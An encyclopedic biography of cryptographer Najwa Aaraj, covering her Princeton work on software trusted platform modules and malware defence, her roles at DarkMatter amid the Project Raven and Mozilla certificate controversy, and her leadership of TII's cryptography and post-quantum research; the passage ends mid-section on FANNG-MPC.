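# Najwa Aaraj: from Princeton cryptography research to chief executive of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute

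## Education, doctoral research at Princeton and early laboratory posts

Najwa Aaraj is a computer engineer and cryptographer who has run the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi since May 2024. TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the government body responsible for the emirate's research and development. According to Inc. Arabia's *Rooted In Resolve* (2025), a magazine profile of Aaraj, TII has two sister organisations, ASPIRE, which brings the needs of industry to the institute, and VentureOne, which turns the institute's results into companies. Aaraj also heads one of those companies, QuantumGate, which sells security products meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

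She took her bachelor's degree in computer and communication engineering at the American University of Beirut. She wrote the two earliest papers listed on her dblp bibliography page, *Najwa Aaraj*, with Ayman Kayssi, an engineering professor at the university. The 2004 paper is about transient current testing, which finds faults in a chip by measuring the brief surge of current it draws when its transistors switch. The 2005 paper proposes a defence against distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target with traffic until it stops responding.

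Aaraj went on to Princeton intending to work on semiconductor circuits. By her account in Inc. Arabia, she changed her mind after watching a team under Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, show how to hack an electronic voting machine. The magazine gives no year, saying only that the machines were new to the US at the time, but American counties had been using them for much longer. The best-known attack by Felten's group, on a Diebold touch-screen machine, became public in September 2006. If that is what she saw, the order of events doesn't quite fit, because her first paper on security in small devices appeared that spring at DATE, a design-automation conference, and the denial-of-service paper is older still. She may have seen an earlier demonstration, or the story may have become neater with retelling. Her publications do support the move from circuits to security, since dblp lists nothing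 by her on circuit testing after 2004 and all her Princeton work involves security.

Her adviser, Niraj Jha, co-authored every paper she published from Princeton, and the two wrote together again after she joined TII. Princeton University's *Niraj Jha's students* lists her as finishing in May 2009 with a thesis titled "Software and hardware architectures for secure system design". *Najwa Aaraj, Ph.D*, on the genealogy site Academic Tree, gives the same adviser and year, but its version of the title ends in "secure computing systems". Jha's own list is probably more reliable.

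That list also partly explains why her papers report energy use as carefully as running time. Jha's group had spent years on low-power design. Two of her regular co-authors, Anand Raghunathan of NEC Laboratories and Srivaths Ravi of Texas Instruments, were former students of his, and Raghunathan's thesis was on power analysis. Two more of Jha's students finished theses in late 2007 on the security of embedded systems, which are computers built into other devices, usually with little processing power, memory or energy. So however much the voting machine contributed to her interest in security, she could join a group that was already working on it.

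Biographies disagree about the field of Aaraj's doctorate. Technology Innovation Institute's *Dr. Najwa Aaraj*, her current official biography, gives it as "Applied Cryptography and Embedded Systems Security", while RSA Conference's *Najwa Aaraj*, which dates from her time at the security company DarkMatter, says computer engineering. Elsewhere, it is given as information security. Her 2007 conference paper lists the address of Princeton's Department of Electrical Engineering. The official wording describes her research reasonably well, though her work on cryptography mostly involved making existing algorithms practical to run on small machines.

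The evidence for two honours comes from her own biographies. According to TII's biography, she graduated "with Highest Distinction" and received Princeton's "Wu Prize of Research Excellence". The Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where she is an adjunct professor, lists an unnamed award from 2008 in its biography, *Najwa Aaraj*. That year would fit a prize for a doctoral student close to finishing, but it is weak confirmation of the Wu Prize.

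The 2006 DATE paper was about face authentication, in which software checks a camera image against a stored record of the owner's face. Aaraj, Ravi, Raghunathan and Jha looked for processor designs that could do this efficiently on an embedded system. A journal version followed in 2007, with "secure" added to "efficient" in the title. The stored face record needs protection because a thief who copies or replaces it defeats the check. The same four researchers found that protecting such records was one use for their next project.

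### A trusted platform module in software

Malicious software that controls a computer can also forge the computer's report on its own condition. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a component, usually a separate chip, that keeps the report where other software cannot rewrite it. The design depends on three functions, which engineers call roots of trust because the rest of the system has to take them as given:

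- The root of trust for measurement computes a fingerprint of a piece of software, typically before it runs.
- The root of trust for storage keeps the fingerprints.
- The root of trust for reporting reads them out reliably to anyone entitled to ask.

The fingerprints come from SHA-1, a hash function that reduces an input of any length to 20 bytes. The TPM keeps them in special registers, and it never simply overwrites a register with a new fingerprint. It joins the new measurement to the old contents and hashes the two together:

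new value = SHA-1(old value ‖ new measurement)

Suppose a register starts at R and the device measures a bootloader with fingerprint a, then a kernel with fingerprint b. The register then holds SHA-1(SHA-1(R ‖ a) ‖ b). Software that runs later can add measurements but cannot remove earlier ones. To reach the expected final value, an attacker would in practice have to present the same measurements in the same order.

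When an outside party wants proof of the device's condition, the TPM signs the register values and sends them for comparison with known good ones. It can also "seal" data, encrypting it so that it can be decrypted only if the registers hold the same values as they did at sealing.

All this signing requires public-key cryptography, in which a device keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. RSA, the older family, relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. The TPM standard of the time used 2048-bit RSA keys, so each private-key operation meant raising a huge number to a huge power. Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) relies instead on the difficulty of working out how many times someone has added a point on a curve to itself. On ordinary computers, the best known attacks on ECC are less effective than those on RSA, so ECC keys can be much shorter. A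 224-bit ECC key is about as strong as a 2048-bit RSA key.

By 2007 several manufacturers were putting Trusted Platform Module (TPM) chips into PCs, but for a cheap handheld device the extra chip took up too much space and cost too much. In *Energy and Execution Time Analysis of a Software-based Trusted Platform Module*, presented at DATE in April 2007, Aaraj, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed running the chip's functions as software on the device's main processor instead. The software would sit in a protected area that the operating system cannot enter, such as the one ARM's TrustZone technology provides.

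The software version offers less physical protection than a TPM chip, which has defences against someone who opens the case and probes the hardware. Given a protected area and memory on the processor chip itself, the software should survive a compromised operating system and a limited number of physical attacks. The authors accept this weakness. They studied whether a small battery-powered machine could run the module at all, and did not attack the module to test its security.

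For the test, they moved an open-source TPM emulator, written for ordinary Linux PCs, to a Sharp Zaurus SL-5600, a handheld organiser with a 400 MHz processor and 32 megabytes of working memory. They measured the voltage across a 0.1-ohm resistor in the power line 25 times a second and used it to calculate the current, power and total energy. They then wrote an ECC engine to replace RSA and repeated the measurements. Each figure is an average over several runs, typically 16.

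The command TPM_MakeIdentity was the worst case. It creates the key that the device uses to sign its reports, so it has to generate and check a key pair and then encrypt the private half. This took 29.63 seconds and 70.94 joules with RSA, but 2.43 seconds and 5.86 joules with ECC, about a twelfth of each. The handheld drew roughly 2.4 watts in both cases, so the energy saving came almost entirely from the shorter running time.

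| Command | Purpose | RSA (2048-bit) | ECC (224-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM_MakeIdentity | create a key for signing reports | 29.63 s | 2.43 s |
| TPM_TakeOwnership | set up the device's main storage key | 28.62 s | 2.39 s |
| TPM_Unseal | open sealed data | 5.52 s | 0.59 s |
| TPM_Sign | sign 20 bytes | 0.90 s | 0.19 s |
| TPM_PcrExtend | update a register | 0.012 s | 0.012 s |

The last row is the register update described above, which uses no public-key cryptography and takes almost no time or energy. Across all commands, ECC was on average 6.51 times faster and used 6.75 times less energy.

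The team also built the module into applications, where the averages rose to 10.25 times faster and 10.75 times less energy. These figures cover only the TPM commands inside each application. They are higher because the applications rely heavily on the slow key-generating commands, where ECC helps most.

Internet telephony is the most favourable case. Before connecting a call, the server checks that nobody has altered each handset's calling program. The handset hashes the program, updates a register, signs the result together with a fresh random number (so that nobody can replay an old answer), and sends it. If the values match a known good version, the server issues a key for encrypting the conversation. On a one-minute call that used 159 joules unprotected, the RSA version added 97 joules and 41 seconds. ECC reduced that intolerable overhead to 9 joules and 4 seconds, which most people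 would accept.

The time needed to seal a 500-byte file of biometric records, the face-authentication case, fell from about 30 seconds to 5. Startup time improved much less. A normal start took 48.3 seconds, and checking every stage of the boot added 89.5 seconds with RSA and 63.3 seconds with ECC. Most of the remaining overhead came from hashing the kernel and the installed programs, which a change of signature algorithm does not speed up. The boot figures are partly estimates because the team had not finished building that application.

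In *Analysis and design of a hardware/software trusted platform module for embedded systems* (2008), Aaraj, Raghunathan and Jha sought to reduce the remaining overhead. They added custom instructions to the Xtensa, a commercial embedded processor, and divided the elliptic-curve cryptography work among several processors on one chip. These changes made individual TPM commands run up to 5.71 times faster.

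Both of the 2007 paper's main ideas, using ECC instead of RSA and running a TPM without a separate chip, later became ordinary practice. The industry standard at the time specified RSA, and the next version, TPM 2.0, added ECC. *fTPM*, by Raj, Saroiu and colleagues, describes a TPM that Microsoft built as firmware inside TrustZone and shipped in all ARM-based Windows mobile devices, which numbered in the millions. It ran much faster than TPM chips.

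Microsoft's engineers also found that TrustZone lacked several things a TPM needs, including secure storage and a dependable source of random numbers. Encrypting the module's data in ordinary storage is not enough, because an attacker can put back an old copy. The engineers had to require some extra hardware and slightly change how a few commands behave. The Princeton team had not faced these difficulties on the Zaurus, where they took random numbers from a general-purpose generator and ran its output through SHA-1. Their paper was early and right about the overhead, but this does not show that either development originated with it. Other people were working on trusted computing for phones at the same time, and the paper cites the industry standards body's existing mobile phone group.

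### Catching malware by watching it run

A TPM can show that a program is the one its owner installed, but not that the program was harmless to begin with. Aaraj's other line of work at Princeton addressed that problem. In *Dynamic Binary Instrumentation-Based Framework for Malware Defense*, Aaraj, Raghunathan and Jha (2008) proposed testing an untrusted program in isolation before giving it access to anything valuable. Dynamic binary instrumentation inserts extra instructions into a compiled program while it runs, so that an observer can record its actions without the source code.

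The system uses two virtual machines, according to *Notes from DIMVA 2008*, a blogger's notes from the conference talk (mtrmac, 2008). A program first runs in a testing environment, where an instrumentation tool called Pin records the paths it takes through its code. The system turns these records into a policy that restricts the program in the production environment to what it did under test. Testing should expose openly malicious behaviour, and the policy should catch a program that turns malicious later.

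The results depend on how thorough the test is. Malware may activate only on a date or command that never comes up in testing. A harmless program may do something new in production, such as opening a rarely used menu, and that will count as a deviation from the policy.

The same three authors partly dealt with this in *A framework for defending embedded systems against software attacks* (2011), which adapts the idea to Linux on ARM processors, the usual kind in handheld devices. They supplemented the test runs with static analysis, which examines code without executing it and so can reach paths that no test run took. They also used the parallel processors on newer embedded chips to speed up the work.

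On detection, they report "a high coverage of considered security threats", but a defence can cover most of the threats its designers considered and still miss an attack they did not think of. Applications took on average 2.72 times as long to run without the optimisations, and up to 1.68 times as long with them, so a ten-second task could take about seventeen seconds. That is a great improvement but still a heavy load for a battery-powered device, and the software TPM had at least confined most of its overhead to the start of a session.

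### NEC, IBM and Intel

According to her biographies, Aaraj worked at three American industrial laboratories before she went into consulting, first as a research staff member at NEC Laboratories in Princeton and then as a research fellow at IBM and Intel. The biographies give no dates for these posts, and other evidence for them is uneven.

Raghunathan worked at NEC while he and Aaraj were writing together. The 2007 paper lists him at NEC and her at the university, so it confirms their collaboration but not her job at NEC. The evidence for that job comes from her biographies.

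Her time at IBM is the best documented of the three early posts. *Optimizing performance of integrity monitoring* (Aaraj, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2015) is an IBM patent, US 8,949,797, with five inventors. The application dates from 16 April 2010, and the patent office granted it on 3 February 2015. One of the articles cited in the patent has a download date of 14 August 2009, three months after she finished at Princeton. This evidence fits her biographies, which place her in an embedded systems security group at IBM's T.J. Watson research centre in New York State soon after her doctorate.

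The invention is a relative of the Princeton malware work. It watches a program for signs that something has tampered with its data while it runs. Checking every piece of data all the time would slow the program badly, checking a sample would miss attacks, and special hardware costs money. The inventors' answer was to work out in advance which data matter, in steps that *Optimizing performance of integrity monitoring* sets out in detail:

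1. Run known malware in a sandbox and record where it gets into the target program. For the Linux kernel, the inventors used rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.
2. Trace backwards through the target's code from those entry points, to find every variable that could affect them.
3. Work out relations between the variables that should always hold, such as x = y + 1. Programmers call these invariants.
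4. Find where the variables sit in memory and place hooks there. When something writes to one of those places, a hook passes control to a security agent outside the monitored system, which checks whether the relation still holds.

If two variables depend on each other, so that checking one already gives information about the other, the monitor can save work by dropping one of them. Putting the agent outside the monitored system also matters, because malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can attack that program directly. A patent is good evidence of who invented something and when, but poor evidence that the invention worked well or that IBM ever used it.

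The only sources for the Intel post are her biographies. TII and OIST say, in nearly identical wording, that she worked on TPMs with Intel's security research group in Portland, Oregon, and contributed to "an early prototype of a TPM 2.0 based firmware". Her 2007 paper would have made her an obvious choice for that work. However, Raj and colleagues describe Microsoft's version as the first implementation, in hardware or software, to support the newly released TPM 2.0 specification. The two statements can both be true if Intel's prototype followed a draft of the standard and never became a finished implementation, as "early prototype" suggests. The biographies' sentence about this work names no product, date or colleague, so it is impossible to tell from it how large her contribution was.

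## Consulting at Booz & Company and cryptography at DarkMatter

After her research posts in the US, Aaraj became a consultant at Booz & Company, the management consulting firm now called Strategy&. She led communications and technology projects for clients on four continents, according to DarkMatter (2016) in a press release about her later promotion. She was a lead senior associate, a management grade below partner, in the US and the Middle East, according to her biography for a 2018 security conference in Beijing. None of her biographies gives dates for the job, but it probably lasted less than five years, since she finished at Princeton in May 2009, worked at IBM and joined DarkMatter in 2014.

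Booz brought her to the UAE. According to Inc. Arabia, she was advising a government entity there when she met Faisal Al Bannai, the founder of DarkMatter, then a young company. Inc. Arabia does not name the entity or give the year they met. Al Bannai, now secretary general of ATRC, was better known at the time in consumer electronics. *Follow The Leader* (Thomas, 2016) introduces him as the founder of Axiom Telecom, a large distributor established in 1997.

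### Posts and products at DarkMatter

Aaraj joined DarkMatter's senior management in 2014 and became vice president of its Special Projects unit. In the 2016 press release, Al Bannai called her "one of the earliest converts" to the company's vision. Inc. Arabia reports that DarkMatter later grew into a US$400 million business, but does not specify whether that figure is revenue or value.

As vice president she oversaw the development and launch of several secure communications products. The one DarkMatter identified by name was Secure Voice and Chat, introduced in early 2016. It was part of a range that also covered video, email, file sharing and the management of phones and other devices. She had already worked with internet telephony at Princeton, where it was one of the test applications for her software TPM. DarkMatter credits her with the product in its announcements but gives no details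 of its encryption, no user numbers and no outside test results, so the announcements are little help in judging how good it was.

On 8 May 2016 DarkMatter announced Aaraj's promotion to senior vice president for special projects. The special projects unit, part of the chief executive's office, looked for new business, supplied the rest of the company with security tools, did research, and helped set up the company's cryptography programme and its test and validation laboratories. Aaraj was to oversee the laboratories, assess the security design of products, and set up projects on authentication and cryptographic systems. Such laboratories normally check that a product works as its maker claims and that its cryptography has no mistakes. DarkMatter did not specify which products its laboratories tested, or against which standards.

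Ten days later she was due to give a keynote at the International Cryptographic Module Conference in Ottawa. DarkMatter said the talk would cover practical attacks that theoretical cryptography and its security proofs usually leave out. A proof typically treats an algorithm as pure mathematics, but a real chip takes time and draws current while it works, and both can vary with the secret key. An attacker can work out the key by measuring current as Aaraj had at Princeton, but with much faster instruments. The talk was also to cover ways to design hardware and software together to prevent such leaks.

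By 2018 she had a broader job as senior vice president of strategy and cryptographic technologies, according to her biography for a conference in Dubai that year. She was responsible for DarkMatter's overall business strategy and for measuring its performance, and she led the development of its cryptographic technologies. The Beijing biography, from the same year, still lists the Special Projects title, but the organisers were probably using an old text, because it gives her "12+ years" of experience and the Dubai one gives "over 15 years". Technology Innovation Institute's biography gives her last DarkMatter title as senior vice president of products and cryptography development, without a date.

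### The ChaCha paper

dblp lists only one publication by Aaraj between 2012 and 2021, *MILP-aided Cryptanalysis of Round Reduced ChaCha* (Aaraj, Caullery and Manzano, 2017). In it, she and two colleagues tried an automated search for weaknesses on a shortened version of ChaCha, a widely used cipher. They posted the paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers share papers before or instead of formal publication, and dblp lists no journal or conference version.

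ChaCha20 is a stream cipher designed by Daniel Bernstein. It expands a short secret key into a long run of random-looking bits and combines them with the message by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) reports that ChaCha20 is about three times as fast as AES, the dominant encryption standard, on devices without special hardware for AES. Aaraj and her colleagues thought ChaCha20 needed more testing because it is supported in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that protects web traffic.

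The cipher starts from sixteen 32-bit numbers. Eight hold the 256-bit key, four are constants, one counts the blocks of output, and three hold a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. The cipher then mixes the numbers four at a time. A single mixing operation, or quarter round, takes four numbers a, b, c and d through these steps:

1. Add b to a. XOR the result into d, and rotate d left by 16 bits.
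2. Add d to c. XOR the result into b, and rotate b left by 12 bits.
3. Add b to a. XOR the result into d, and rotate d left by 8 bits.
4. Add d to c. XOR the result into b, and rotate b left by 7 bits.

Each round consists of four quarter rounds, and the rounds alternate between the columns and the diagonals of a four-by-four square of numbers. After 20 rounds the cipher adds the starting numbers to the result, which gives 64 bytes of output.

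No published attack comes close to breaking all 20 rounds, so analysts attack shortened versions of the cipher to see how many rounds they can break. The rounds beyond that number are its security margin. Bellini, Gerault and colleagues (2023) explain in *Boosting Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha7 with MILP* that confidence in ciphers of this type depends largely on how much analysis they have survived.

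In one method, differential cryptanalysis, the analyst follows two inputs that differ in a few chosen bits and tries to predict how their outputs will differ. XOR and rotation change the difference in a completely predictable way, but addition is harder to predict because of the carries. Suppose two numbers differ only in their lowest bit, and the cipher adds the same unknown number to both. If that number is even, the sums also differ only in the lowest bit, but if it is odd, a carry spreads the difference further. The simpler outcome therefore has probability 1/2. A chain of predicted differences is called a trail, and each uncertain carry halves its probability, so a trail with 40 of them has probability 2^-40.

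The number of possible trails is enormous. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives the search to a general-purpose solver, which finds the smallest value of some total while obeying a set of linear inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Bellini, Gerault and colleagues, in *The Window Heuristic*, set out a standard way to do this. Each bit of difference becomes a variable that is 1 if the two inputs differ there and 0 if they match. For an XOR with input differences x and y and output difference z, the solver gets an extra variable t, also 0 or 1, and these conditions:

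t ≥ x, t ≥ y, t ≥ z, x + y + z ≥ 2t, x + y + z ≤ 2

Together, these conditions allow either none or exactly two of the three bits to differ, which is how XOR behaves. Addition needs many more conditions, 13(n − 1) + 5 for n-bit numbers, so each of the 16 additions in a ChaCha round needs 408. The solver minimises the number of uncertain carries, so its best solution is the most probable trail.

Aaraj, Caullery and Manzano looked for three kinds of weakness. They found differential trails for up to two rounds, but linear approximations for only one. Linear approximations are equations between input and output bits that hold more or less often than chance. Even for one round, they found no integral properties, which are patterns in the sum of the outputs for a structured set of inputs.

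None of this threatens the full cipher, and the paper is better read as a trial of MILP on ChaCha than as an advance in attacking it. The failure to find an integral property is also weak evidence of strength, because a search can miss one and other methods had already gone much further. Bellini and colleagues' history of the subject begins with a 2008 attack by Aumasson and others, which recovered the key from seven rounds in about 2^248 steps. By 2017 other researchers had reduced that to about 2^235. These attacks need far too many steps to carry out, but fewer than trying all 2^256 keys.

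The approach did prove useful later. At TII's Cryptography Research Centre, Bellini and colleagues used MILP to find better linear trails as part of a combined attack, reducing the complexity of breaking seven rounds to about 2^207. In *The Window Heuristic*, they shrank the search by limiting how far carries could spread, and found the first four-round differential trail with a probability above 2^-256. Aaraj is not an author of either paper. The best key-recovery attacks in 2026, from *Enhanced Differential-Linear Cryptanalysis of ChaCha Based on Bit Puncturing* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), take about 2^142 steps for seven rounds and 2^242 for seven and a half, leaving a margin of more than half of the cipher's 20 rounds.

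### Project Raven and the certificate dispute

In January 2019, Reuters reported that former American intelligence operatives had helped the UAE spy on its opponents through a secret operation called Project Raven, and that the operation had moved to DarkMatter in 2016. The alleged targets included journalists and human rights activists. One alleged tool, Karma, broke into iPhones.

The report soon affected DarkMatter's business as a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. A browser accepts a site's certificate if it can trace the signatures on it back to a root certificate that the browser's maker trusts. DarkMatter was issuing certificates under QuoVadis, an authority that browsers already trusted, and had asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to trust its own root certificates. A dishonest authority could issue a false certificate for a bank or email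 service, letting an eavesdropper on the network pose as the real site and read the traffic.

On 22 February 2019 Mozilla's Wayne Thayer opened a public discussion about whether to trust DarkMatter. Thayer (2019), in *DarkMatter Concerns*, cited Reuters and two earlier reports as "credible evidence" that spying was a key part of the company's business, but wrote that Mozilla knew of no direct evidence that anyone had misused DarkMatter's certificates. One participant objected that Mozilla would be judging a company on suspicion, when other certificate authorities on its list had blemished records too. Another replied that anyone using secret flaws to break into iPhones probably had some for Firefox as well, though he admitted this was "a leap".

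Corey Bonnell, another participant, found a technical fault in DarkMatter's certificates. Industry rules required every certificate's serial number to contain at least 64 random bits, to make it unpredictable. DarkMatter's serial numbers were 64 bits long, but the leading bit was zero in all 23 certificates he first checked. The odds of that happening by chance are about one in 8.4 million, so the numbers almost certainly had 63 random bits at most. He later found the same pattern in 235 certificates. This broke the rules but was no sign of spying, and Mozilla did not base its decision on it.

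Scott Rea, the senior vice president whose Trust Services unit ran the certificate business, issued the company's denial the next day. He wrote that DarkMatter worked only on defensive security, secure communications and digital transformation. He added that it had never operated or managed "non-defensive cyber activities" against people of any nationality, and never would.

Thayer recommended on 9 July that Mozilla reject the request and stop trusting the certificates DarkMatter already had. He wrote that there were "solid arguments on both sides" but that continued trust would be a significant risk to users, Ionut Arghire reported in SecurityWeek. A week later his colleague Kathleen Wilson agreed. She compared Mozilla to the guarantor of a large loan, who should be very sure of the borrower because there is no remedy after a default. DarkMatter could still work under an established authority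 that kept control of the keys and checked who owned each website. *Appeal to Mozilla Foundation Board of Directors* (2019) formally challenged the decision the same day on behalf of DarkMatter and Digital Trust, the affiliate that had taken over the application. Mozilla's decision was a judgement about risk and did not establish that DarkMatter had hacked anyone or issued a false certificate in order to spy.

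Stronger evidence about the hacking came from an American criminal case in September 2021. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke admitted a statement of facts under oath. All three were former members of the US armed forces who had worked for an American contractor that provided hacking services to the UAE government under US export licences. From January 2016 they did similar work, without a licence, for an Emirati competitor that the agreement calls only "U.A.E. CO". Their group there, known as CIO, worked from the same building as before and collected data from thousands of targets around the world.

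CIO bought code for breaking into phones from two American companies, paying one about $750,000 and the other more than $1.3 million, and built it into two systems, KARMA and KARMA 2. Both worked without the phone's owner clicking on anything. KARMA 2 succeeded in 90 to 95 percent of attempts until a software update in August 2017 made it much less effective. The three men agreed to pay $1.685 million between them and to give up any chance of a US security clearance, and prosecutors deferred the charges for three years. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, this was the first time the department had charged hacking as a breach of arms-export rules.

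The agreement does not identify U.A.E. CO as DarkMatter, but the two are very likely the same company. Fox Business, reporting the case, placed the three men in Project Raven, and the move from an American contractor to an Emirati company in early 2016 matches what Reuters had reported about DarkMatter. If U.A.E. CO was DarkMatter, Rea's denial was wrong when he made it, because the admitted operations ran until November 2019. The agreement does not show whether he knew about them. The company was not a party to the case, so the agreement contains admissions by three of its former managers but no court finding against it.

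Aaraj and her Special Projects unit do not appear in the US agreement or in the statements by Thayer, Rea and Wilson. The admitted hacking took place in CIO, and the certificates belonged to Rea's unit. U.A.E. CO also provided ordinary cybersecurity services, so having worked there is not evidence of taking part in the hacking or knowing about it. But most people and companies are unnamed in the agreement, so her absence from it does not show what she knew.

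### Talks about a research institute

Aaraj told Inc. Arabia that she and Al Bannai discussed the UAE's need for a research organisation while she was at DarkMatter, "much before TII came into being". They wanted it to develop advanced technology that the country would control itself and that would have enough commercial potential to support new companies. She gave this account in 2025, when she was running TII and Al Bannai headed the council above it, and the magazine quotes no document or other witness from the DarkMatter period. Still, the two had worked together since 2014, and her unit at DarkMatter had combined research with the search for new business. She said that joining the institute and helping to set it up was "a no brainer".

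## Building TII's Cryptography Research Centre

It is unclear when Aaraj left DarkMatter for the institute she had discussed with Al Bannai. According to her OIST biography, she has been chief researcher of TII's Cryptography Research Centre (CRC) since May 2019. But TII dates only from May 2020, and Warner's April 2021 profile in The National, *Meet the Abu Dhabi cryptographer keeping your personal data safe*, puts the appointment in 2020. She may have spent a year preparing before the institute formally existed, but 2020 is the safer date for the post.

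In a press release of 14 December 2020, TII (2020) described the centre as new and named Aaraj as its chief researcher. The CRC was one of TII's seven original centres, and TII named no other head in its early announcements. Aaraj also told Inc. Arabia that she had helped to set up the institute. "Founding leader" is therefore a fair description, although the term isn't in her official biography.

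By April 2021 she had a team of 50 and about a dozen vacancies. In November she told Security Middle East, in *Algorithm age*, that the centre had 59 researchers, scientists and engineers of 28 nationalities. Marc Manzano, her co-author on the 2017 ChaCha paper, wrote three more papers with her in 2021 and 2022, according to dblp.

The centre's six outside advisers all worked in Europe. The best known, Joan Daemen of Radboud University in the Netherlands, co-designed the cipher that became AES and the hash function that became SHA-3. TII also signed agreements with universities, which TII (2021) describes project by project. Yale was to work on hardware for post-quantum cryptography and on spiking neural networks, which pass information in brief pulses as nerve cells do. Ruhr University Bochum was to work on private computing in the cloud, and the Polytechnic University of Turin was to analyse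 ciphers similar to ChaCha. Researchers from Bochum and Turin later produced work with the centre.

### Two libraries and the quantum threat

A cryptographic library is a set of ready-made routines that programmers use to encrypt, sign or verify data. On 22 December 2020 TII (2020) announced the UAE's "first national and sovereign crypto library", built from "custom symmetric and asymmetric cryptographic primitives". Symmetric algorithms use one shared secret key, and asymmetric means public-key. The centre had already released several versions of the library and was working on putting it into the country's critical infrastructure.

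Three months later TII (2021) announced a post-quantum library written in C, with a matching version for FPGAs, which are chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Aaraj said that several secure communication products already used it. TII did not name the products or the algorithms in either library, so outsiders cannot judge the libraries' quality from the announcements.

Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attack by quantum ones. It is needed because a large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, which finds hidden repetition, against both RSA and ECC.

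An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Take some number a and divide its successive powers by N. The remainders repeat after a certain number of steps, r. If r is even, then

(a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1) is a multiple of N,

and usually each bracket shares one prime with N. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so r is 4. The brackets are 48 and 50, which share the factors 3 and 5 with 15.

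With a 2048-bit N, no published method finds r in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. A quantum computer can hold a combination of many exponents and compute all their remainders together. It can't print them all out, but a further operation, the quantum Fourier transform, cancels most of the possible outcomes and leaves those from which r is easy to calculate.

In ECC, the public key is a point Q = kP, where P is a known point and k is the secret. The expression xP + yQ gives the same point when x increases by k and y decreases by 1. This is also a repeating pattern, and finding it reveals k. Since ECC keys are shorter, breaking them should take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA keys of similar conventional strength. The switch to ECC that made Aaraj's software TPM practical would therefore not help against quantum attacks.

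No publicly known quantum computer is big enough to do this to real keys. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once such a machine exists, which is a good reason to change early. *Securing the Quantum Future Demands Action Today* (Al Kuwaiti and Aaraj, 2025) makes a general case for urgency. Al Kuwaiti wrote it as chairman of the UAE Cybersecurity Council and Aaraj as head of TII.

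Post-quantum algorithms rely on problems for which nobody knows a fast quantum method, but nobody has proved that none exists. In her interview with Security Middle East, Aaraj accurately described such algorithms as "thought to be secure", but she also said that her library's protection "cannot be breached even by sophisticated quantum computers", which nobody can know.

### National algorithms and public standards

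Aaraj believes the algorithms that protect the UAE's financial, defence and health data should be developed in the country and belong exclusively to it. According to Warner, she argues that a country without such control is open to a growing number of threats.

A country that adopts foreign standards may be adopting a weakness that somebody else already knows about. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It withdrew the design in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had planted a back door in it.

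Most cryptographers would draw a different lesson from the same case. Two outside researchers were able to point out the possible back door in 2007 because the design was public. Since the nineteenth century the field's rule has been that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing a design also lets outsiders attack it for years, as they have with ChaCha. A secret national algorithm gets tested by its owner's staff and by foreign spies, who don't report what they find.

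A country can have sovereignty without secret algorithms by writing and checking its own software for public ones, which protects it against faults planted in imported products. TII's word "custom" suggests that its first library went beyond public algorithms, and if so, the usual objection to secret ones applies. But the centre did publish some of its own designs, including Farasha, a 2022 scheme for turning a key and an input into random-looking output, and Aaraj said the libraries would support standards as they appeared.

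The centre took a larger part in public testing through NIST, which began choosing post-quantum standards in 2016 and published the first three in 2024. NIST runs the process in the open and promises on its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page to post all relevant comments on each candidate in full. In 2022, two researchers broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on a single processor core.

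TII says it contributed to HQC, a method for agreeing on a secret key that NIST plans to standardise in 2027. HQC's designers first submitted it in 2017, before TII existed, so TII's contribution must have come through later revisions or through designers who joined the institute afterwards.

The CRC also took part in NIST's separate search for more signature schemes. NIST wanted schemes that did not depend on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of its three chosen signature schemes, in case someone found a way to attack lattice-based schemes. ATRC (2023) announced the CRC's involvement in the submissions in July 2023. One of them, MiRitH's *A MinRank in the Head Digital Signature Scheme*, was a joint project with the Turin polytechnic.

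NIST accepted 40 candidates, seven of them with TII members on the team. In October 2024 NIST used public feedback and its own reviews to cut the field to 14, of which TII researchers had worked on six. They and their partners then reduced the signature sizes, according to TII (2025). The second round ended in May 2026 after 18 months of public attacks, as Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round* describes. Nine schemes remain, and TII has researchers on two of them:

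- **SDitH** relies on a problem from error-correcting codes. Given a matrix H and a vector s, the attacker must find a vector e with He = s that has only a few non-zero entries. Without that last condition the problem would be easy.
- **SQIsign** uses elliptic curves, but its secret concerns maps between curves and not a multiple of a point, so Shor's algorithm does not solve it.

SDitH is not on TII's list of its first-round candidates, so TII's researchers probably joined that team later. Having members on two of the last nine teams is still a good result for a centre that was less than three years old when submissions closed. dblp lists no paper by Aaraj on any of these schemes, which suggests she contributed by hiring and directing the people who worked on them.

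### FANNG-MPC: a neural network on private data

The centre also worked on ways to compute with data that must stay secret. Aaraj and five co-authors published a long survey of fully homomorphic encryption in Proceedings of the IEEE in 2022. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each encrypted number contains a small random error, which grows with every operation, especially multiplication. If the error grows too large, decryption gives the wrong answer, so much of the difficulty is in keeping it small.

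*FANNG-MPC* (Aaraj, Aly and colleagues, 2025; preprint December 2023) combines this with secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. A typical user might be a hospital that isn't allowed to reveal a scan but wants to run it through the neural network of a company that won't reveal the network's parameters.

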